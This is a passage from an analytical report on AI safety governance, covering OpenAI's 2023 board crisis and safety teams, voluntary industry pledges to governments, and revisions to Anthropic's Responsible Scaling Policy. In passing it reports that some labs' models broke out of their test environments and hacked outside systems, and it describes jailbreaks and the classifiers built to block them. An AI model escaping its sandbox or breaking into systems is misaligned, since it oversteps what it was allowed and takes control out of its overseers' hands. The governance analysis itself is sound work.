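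The directors also complained of hearing about major products late. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that ChatGPT existed, according to Robertson and Lopatto. Directors can't judge whether a product is safe if they don't know the company is releasing it, so a chief executive's candour matters more at a company like OpenAI than at most others. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

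The evidence therefore suggests that the directors, whose job included overseeing safety, removed Altman because they thought they could not oversee him. They were not trying to stop a particular model.

### Why formal authority failed

WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors lost because other people controlled the staff, money and computing power that OpenAI needed.

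Microsoft supplied money and computing power. "If there's no funding, there is no big computer," Sutskever said at the trial. Microsoft could not vote on the dismissal, but it could offer the staff jobs. An employee who resigns alone gives up a salary and perhaps a fortune, with little effect on the company. Employees risk much less when nearly all of them threaten to leave together for jobs that are already waiting, and the company might not survive their departure. Staff have threatened to leave companies to press for more caution, but here they used the threat against the board responsible for safety.

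Microsoft's offer also undermined the board's last option, which was to let OpenAI collapse. Sutskever testified that when executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. In principle she had a point, because the board's duty was to humanity and not to the company. But destroying OpenAI would probably not have stopped its work, because the same people would have carried on at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the letter because she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety.

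Equity gave employees a more selfish reason to sign. They held stakes in the subsidiary, as the investors did, and these would have been worth little if the company had collapsed. In 2026 Sutskever put his stake at about $7 billion, though he testified that he had not worried about losing equity during the crisis. The 747 signatures don't show how many people signed for the money, how many signed out of loyalty to Altman and how many, like Campbell, were choosing what they saw as the safer employer.

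A simpler explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. He had not spoken to several people whose experiences the memo described, and he knew of no other director who had. Murati, the main source of the case against Altman, wanted him to stay. She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

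Both explanations are probably right. Microsoft and the staff could have fought any dismissal, but the directors gave nobody outside the board a reason to take their side. The episode is therefore good evidence that a board can't remove a popular chief executive on legal authority alone. It is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop one dangerous release if it explained why, because many employees had joined for the mission and might have accepted that decision.

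No one has identified a decision about training, releases, spending or anything else that OpenAI made differently because of the dismissal. It mostly hurt the directors themselves, and Campbell testified that their successors lacked the same kind of safety experience.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI had announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Its job was to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined, which OpenAI said nobody yet knew how to do. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

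Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the safety team never received anything close to that share, according to six people familiar with its work. It got far less through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had prevented its more ambitious projects.

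The promise was hard to enforce because nobody had defined it. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the last year. The amount was also based on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power had increased fivefold, the entire pledge would have come to 4% of the new total. OpenAI could have argued in early 2024 that it still had three years to deliver, but it could no longer argue that once it had disbanded the team.

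OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024. He had not returned to work since November, and he later testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Leike resigned two days after him. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months.

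It is unclear whether the failed dismissal caused the team's shortage of chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, and sources also said Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. If that is right, the executives gave other uses of the chips priority despite a public promise, and were not punishing the team.

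Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and answered that OpenAI should put more effort into testing models under development than into theoretical work on future ones. That is a reasonable approach to safety research, but it doesn't explain why the company promised the computing power and then withheld it.

Departing staff had a financial reason to keep quiet about all this. Their exit agreements allowed OpenAI to take back equity they had already earned if they criticised the company, or even acknowledged that the clause existed. After the news site Vox exposed the terms, Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He also said that OpenAI had never enforced it, though the threat alone could silence people.

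The Superalignment team constrained OpenAI only to the extent that the company spent money and chips on research it would not otherwise have done. It spent some, but nobody outside the company knows how much. OpenAI's pledge of resources to the team is a clearer example of safety-washing, because the team did real work but received far less than OpenAI claimed to be giving it. The pledge did little to constrain OpenAI because it was so vague that outsiders learned of the shortfall only when people risked their jobs or their equity to describe it.

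### Later changes to the safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since. Days after Superalignment ended, the board formed a new safety committee with Altman among its leaders, as Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team*. At the end of 2024 the company dissolved Campbell's team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AI as capable as people and how to reduce them. Its members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, so she left. She told the jury that it would be hard for OpenAI to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

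In February 2026 OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic to lead the team that assesses catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI denies this, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the board's safety committee that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or consult outside experts. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

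These changes show that management can move, split up or dismiss safety staff whenever it chooses. A safety team that depends on the executives it is supposed to restrain therefore has little protection unless someone above those executives is willing to step in. The changes don't prove that OpenAI does less safety research than it did in 2023, because a company can close a team and continue its work elsewhere.

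### The 2025 restructuring

Defenders of OpenAI can point out that it now has stronger oversight than it had in 2023. After Altman returned, the new board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The October 2025 restructuring brought larger changes, which differed from OpenAI's original proposal.

In December 2024 OpenAI planned to become an ordinary public benefit corporation, a business that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to Not For Private Gain, a separate nonprofit would have run charitable projects with no explicit connection to AI safety. Investors had a strong interest in a conversion because the $6.6 billion they had provided in late 2024 would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company.

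The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to the loss of nonprofit control, and Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the agreements they reached. The agreements left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the company, with a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release. Investors also got much of what they wanted, because the caps on their returns were removed. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the foundation's stake at closing as 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

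This arrangement fixes some of the weaknesses that defeated the old board. The committee can delay one model without dismissing anybody, and staff are much less likely to revolt over a few weeks' delay than over the loss of their chief executive. The board also has the backing of officials, whereas in 2023 the directors answered to nobody, so nobody with authority was obliged to support them. The attorneys general are now entitled to regular meetings with the nonprofit's board, and Delaware's has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

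OpenAI still depends on its investors and staff, and the financial pressure on safety decisions may be worse now that the foundation's own wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares. One of the company's lawyers said at the trial that the stake had grown to about $200 billion. The foundation's directors are supposed to ignore stockholders' interests when they decide on safety, but the foundation is one of the largest stockholders, and a long delay that hurt the share price would also shrink its charitable budget.

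Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, though it does little to support the case for nonprofit control. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, later testified about the two delays the committee requested, and his testimony is better evidence against Weissman's claim.

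The agreements also required the foundation to have, within a year, a second director who did not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, took that seat in September 2026. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He brings the technical knowledge of safety that Campbell found missing in the directors who arrived after the dismissal. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

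It is not yet clear that the restructuring meets that standard. OpenAI did give up its plan to escape the nonprofit's control, and commercial interest alone would not have produced that result, because the company and its investors had wanted to end that control. The two attorneys general deserve most of the credit. They had the power to intervene because a charity was giving up control of a valuable business, and they would have had that power even if the board had never dismissed Altman.

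A change in who controls a company does not by itself constrain what it trains, releases or spends. Kolter's two delays may have constrained OpenAI. If Altman opposed them and the committee prevailed, it has already done something the 2023 board could not, but if management was happy to wait, the committee's power remains untested.

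## Voluntary pledges to governments, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power and joined six other companies in making safety commitments to the White House. Developers made further pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. All three rounds were voluntary, so their effect depended on how much a company minded being seen to break its word, and on whether anyone could tell that it had. A promise to a government might still be harder to break than a company's promise about its own budget.

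### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first set of commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, which means having people attack them in search of dangers, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They pledged to protect their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. They also agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish reports on what models can and can't do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

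At first these promises covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). A company that lagged behind could have released an untested model as powerful as GPT-4 without breaking its word. In September 2023 the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies complied.

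Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, setting out the thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. As written, this was much stronger than anything in the 2023 commitments, but each company chose its own thresholds.

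On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter). The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed for their companies, and president Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

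*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four undertakings. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all these groups and ensure the company acts on them.

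The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Mascellino mentions no deadline for setting up the four layers and no penalty for failing to do so. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

### How the companies scored

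Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had kept the 2023 commitments by dividing the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that used their original wording. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. The researchers scored 16 companies on every indicator, based on evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

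The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The leading developers may have taken their promises more seriously, but some of the commitments also suited them better, because several other signatories mostly don't develop models.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Many companies probably had some security but did not disclose it, since they have a strong commercial reason to protect weights that were very expensive to train. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish any. A zero therefore means that outsiders could not check whether a company had kept its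 promise. That is a real failing in a public promise, but it does not show that the weights were unprotected.

The method can also give a company too high a score. The researchers did not use leaks or press reports, so Kahn's evidence that OpenAI had left its Superalignment team badly short of chips could not lower OpenAI's score, even though the commitments included advancing safety research and empowering safety teams.

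In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) worked with the nonprofit SaferAI to score 12 safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible for the decisions. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

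Such a young industry could be expected to fall short of nuclear power, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped write the standard they used. Comparing the companies with each other avoids both problems. A developer that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most developers had left out promises that at least one competitor had made. The gap was widest in governance, where it would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

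The frameworks were also vague on the most important points. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry as each company used another's conduct to justify its own.

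Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. But a vague framework is a problem whatever the company does in practice, because if it does not say what would trigger a pause, nobody can show that the company should have paused and didn't.

### How much of the accord was new

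*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices in the 2026 accord. OpenAI, for example, had a board safety committee with explicit power to halt a release, a power that the accord's description of such committees does not mention. Leading developers also had internal controls, though OpenAI's had not prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

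Outside testing was already gaining support before the accord. Two weeks earlier, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had prompted those talks with an essay in July. OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to admit embedded evaluators, and Musk wanted companies to test each other's models. If these companies bring in more outside testers in 2027, the accord will be only part of the reason.

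The accord does address some real weaknesses. It includes an internal team to check the controls, whereas most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read contained nothing on internal audit. It also gives directors a way to hear about problems that executives might prefer to ignore. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It would be harder to keep such warnings from a committee that hears from the safety team directly. Meta, Nvidia and xAI may have had to create some of these arrangements, but the accord is barely two months old and it's too early to know what they have done.

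Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She thinks testers also need agreed standards of measurement, a way to tell outsiders when a model fails, and a rule requiring companies to fix what testers find. Otherwise, she said, evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise". Under the accord, companies are supposed to fix problems, but their own staff and directors decide when a problem counts as fixed.

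### Pledges instead of laws

Critics worry that voluntary pledges take the place of laws. The experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz suggest that this risk is greatest when a whole industry takes part. The accord covers most of the leading American developers, and officials have openly presented it as an alternative to regulation. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the unveiling. David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation that still left some questions unanswered.

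But a pledge displaces a law only if the law would otherwise have passed. Trump had already resisted calls for new AI rules, so the accord probably didn't change his mind. It could matter more in Congress, where opponents of the FRONTIER Act can now argue that companies have already agreed to outside audits. The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence of their motives. OpenAI had endorsed the bill before it signed the accord, which would be odd if its only aim was to avoid regulation, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

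The 2023 commitments did not prevent regulation in the short term. The companies had said they would follow them until rules on the same issues came into force, and in October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that imposed some mandatory requirements. In January 2025, President Donald Trump rescinded the order, which had been the government's main attempt to bind the companies. The voluntary commitments remained in place.

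### How company policies became law

Defenders of pledges can argue better from the history of safety frameworks. These began as company policies, and in Seoul the companies promised governments that they would publish them. Legislators then built on the frameworks. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general models can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use internally.

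Some developers now want to extend this process. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published a proposal in June 2026 for a federal law that would codify recent and pending state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism". A practice that began inside a few companies could therefore bind all their American competitors. Legislators would have found it harder to require a kind of document that no company had ever written, because developers could have said it was impractical.

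However, a law that enforces a company's own framework is only as strict as that framework. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Suppose one developer writes that it will pause training when a model passes a certain test, and another writes that it may consider pausing. If both models pass and both developers keep training, the state has a case against the first developer but almost none against the second. This gives developers' lawyers a reason to remove firm promises from the frameworks.

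There are signs that this has happened. OpenAI's newer framework, written with these laws in mind, is vaguer than its older one about working with third parties. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. They could not always tell a reasonable correction from a weakened commitment, because many changes came without an explanation. The European approach is less vulnerable because officials set criteria that the document has to meet.

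### Whether a pledge changed a release

None of the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues used covers whether a company delayed or withheld a model. The closest one covers whether the company reported the tests it used to decide that a model was fit to deploy. A company could score 100% and still release every model on schedule. Neither compliance study identifies a release that a pledge changed, though neither was designed to find one.

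The pledges did produce documents. Meta published its framework in February 2025, the month of the French summit. Steven Adler cited the framework's lateness as evidence against the race to the top, and the timing suggests that the deadline set in Seoul influenced Meta more than Anthropic's example did.

Some of the 2023 commitments required companies to spend money as well as write reports. Building tools to mark AI-generated images takes engineers' time and probably brings in little revenue, so that commitment is a plausible example of a small constraint. The red-teaming commitment is a weaker example, because OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before it made the White House commitments.

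In Seoul, companies promised to withhold a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This promise could directly change a release, but showing that it had would require a model that crossed a written threshold and evidence that the company would otherwise have released it sooner. When the threshold is a word like "severe", executives can nearly always decide that a model has not reached it. Even in a clear case, the summit might not be the cause. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, so they might have delayed the same model without signing in Seoul. A delay at a company that wrote its first framework to meet the summit's deadline, such as Meta, would be much stronger evidence of the summit's effect.

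To make this easier to judge, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a pledge, what they have done to fulfil each part of it and whether they have acted differently because of it. Reports on the 2026 accord would be due at the end of March 2027, but its reported terms do not require signatories to write them.

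## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The company promised in it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under this policy, it put expensive new safeguards on its models in 2025. It withdrew the promise to stop training in February 2026.

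### How the 2023 policy worked

The policy covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A chess program would be ASL-1. Anthropic placed its best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to be much more useful than a search engine. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to write tests for it before training any ASL-3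 model.

Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to protect a model against theft before training it, and guard against misuse before anyone, including its own staff, used it. The key clause committed the company to pause scaling, delay new models, or both, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

A pause is useful only if the company notices the danger in time, so Anthropic also set a testing schedule. It promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as extra computing power. It aimed to flag a model while it would still take six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided being flagged could grow only fourfold before the next test, which would then flag it before it reached that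 level. If a model overshot anyway, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

Anthropic anticipated some of the excuses it might later make for not pausing. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It said it would consider substantially loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

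But Anthropic could also amend the policy through its ordinary process, and nobody outside the company could veto the change. The board had to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had to publish it before acting on it.

### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found a few lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin. Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, changed both rules. It allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three, and it dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet measure one with confidence. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement that staff argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold.

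These changes are defensible, since keeping a bad test doesn't improve safety. But they made the policy rely on the judgement of Anthropic's employees instead of numbers that outsiders could check. A new footnote also reversed part of the 2023 policy by letting Anthropic lower its requirements if another frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for each new level before training models at the level below, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels. The same revision separated two thresholds for AI that does AI research, one for automating entry-level work and one for dramatically accelerating progress, and gave more detail on the safeguards each would require. The promise to stop remained, though with the new exception for reckless rivals. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's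 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from May, still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

### ASL-3 and Claude Opus 4

That same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, its first use of them. This is the best evidence that the policy changed what the company did, partly because Anthropic applied the safeguards without knowing whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. In such cases it chose to apply the safeguards.

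The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that score text for signs of danger, in this case help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One checks what the user asks and another checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it, so the system can stop the answer partway. In the design Anthropic had published in October 2024, other models would re-examine conversations more slowly, and staff would respond quickly to new jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Vetted users could get exemptions for legitimate work. Anthropic also planned tighter security for its model weights, with more than one person required to authorise access.

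The classifiers cost money and inconvenienced some users. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic found that an early version added about 24% to the computing power needed to run a model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. The version on Opus 4 may have needed more or less computing power than that. A company short of chips would notice an extra 24%, because it could otherwise sell that capacity to customers.

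Anthropic has given different impressions of how costly its safeguards are. In February 2026 it wrote that it had introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", which supported its argument that later levels would be much harder. Mowshowitz reported that in October 2026 Amodei, responding to criticism of the company from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, listed the biological safeguards among things that had been very costly commercially. Both descriptions could be true if the filters became stricter in between, but each suited the argument Anthropic was making at the time.

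Commercial interest alone would have produced some protection against biological misuse. A developer whose model helped to kill thousands of people might not survive the lawsuits, and some rivals have since adopted similar classifiers. But commercial interest alone is less likely to have led Anthropic to filter its customers' requests this heavily and this early, for a model that might not have been dangerous. No law required it to in May 2025. The credit belongs partly to Anthropic's own leaders and staff, and partly to outsiders. Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, which later became METR, were developing the idea of a responsible scaling policy before Anthropic adopted one, and ARC Evals advised on the text. ASL-3 therefore looks like a real constraint on how Anthropic released its models. It is not publicly known whether it also delayed any of them.

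Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard just before it had to meet it. On May 14, 2025, about a week before launching Opus 4, it amended a footnote on which thieves the security had to stop. Previously, the only insiders it did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state, but the amendment extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that a terrorist was more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than from a stolen model, and that few employees would be capable of the theft. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but the timing suggests that Anthropic was not ready to meet the wider standard and changed the rule instead of delaying the model.

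### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations contain the demanding safeguards for the most dangerous models, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
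|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | When it has a significant lead, or when all its close rivals have strong safeguards and it does not |
| Dangerous models from rivals | No excuse for lower standards | A possible reason to go ahead, if the board and the trust approve |
| Safeguards for the next level | Defined before training reaches the level below | A strong argument for safety, recommended to the whole industry |

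Anthropic is still obliged to delay in two situations, but these leave a large gap. If it is ahead, it will wait for a strong argument that its model is safe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its rivals at the frontier are careful, it will be at least as careful as they are. Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together and one of them is reckless, which is the situation safety advocates worry about most.

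Anthropic retained some commitments that do not depend on what anyone else does. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic must maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The company must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for improving its safeguards, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress towards the roadmap's goals, which are "not hard commitments".

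Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one developer can't control the total risk. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

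Anthropic also said that two of its hopes from 2023 had not been met. It had expected tests to show dangerous capabilities clearly, which would help persuade governments and rivals to act. But the results were ambiguous, and by the time a long laboratory study was finished, more powerful models were available. It had also hoped that governments would help with safeguards that no company could achieve alone, such as security against the world's most capable state hackers, which the research institute RAND considers "currently not possible". The US government had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have betrayed the purpose of the policy.

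Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Tech Trenches' blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the promise to pause was the only part of the 2023 policy that bound the company, and that the rest described process. ASL-3 shows that this is an overstatement, although Anthropic might not have built the classifiers so quickly if it had been free to release a model without them.

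A better objection is that Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it wrote the first version of the policy, and it specifically refused to let their conduct lower its standards. That version allowed a major loosening only in an emergency, so Anthropic already had an exception it could use if the situation it feared arose, in which it paused while reckless rivals raced ahead. In 2026 it conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". The difficulty of stopping state hackers is a good reason not to promise protection against them, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not keep a promise to pause for safeguards within its own power. Anthropic credits the old policy with making staff treat safeguards as requirements for a launch, and it gave up much of that pressure when it dropped the threat of a pause at higher levels.

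Amodei told Calvin that the changes were necessary for flexibility. Anthropic has since added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and would "strongly consider" doing so even when the policy does not require it. This has some value as a statement of intent, but any company is free to pause.

### Clauses about rivals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let their safeguards depend on what their competitors do. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its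 2025 framework that some safeguards do little for society unless everyone adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others across the field did the same.

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI keeps its safeguards by default and must explain publicly if it lowers them because of a rival. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the strongest obligations begin only when the company is clearly ahead or has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Google DeepMind's approach is closer to Anthropic's because it also treats the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

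All three companies can plausibly defend these clauses with the same argument about collective action. But together, the clauses mean one reckless release could give every leading developer a reason to lower its standards. They also leave each company to judge the others' safeguards, which it mostly can't see.

### The November 2026 threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met one of the policy's most serious thresholds, which covers AI that speeds up AI development. Faster development could bring other dangers before anyone has prepared for them.

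Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways to meet this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, to two years' worth in one, that Anthropic can plausibly attribute in large part to automated research and that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. For example, if developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a normal year, models improve by a factor of 9. At double the pace, they would improve by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81, in a year. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July, and acknowledged that it was hard to put into practice.

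*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the disclosure through three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not appear to meet it. The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

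Some outsiders had reached this conclusion earlier. On November 6, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold, relying on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR relied on.

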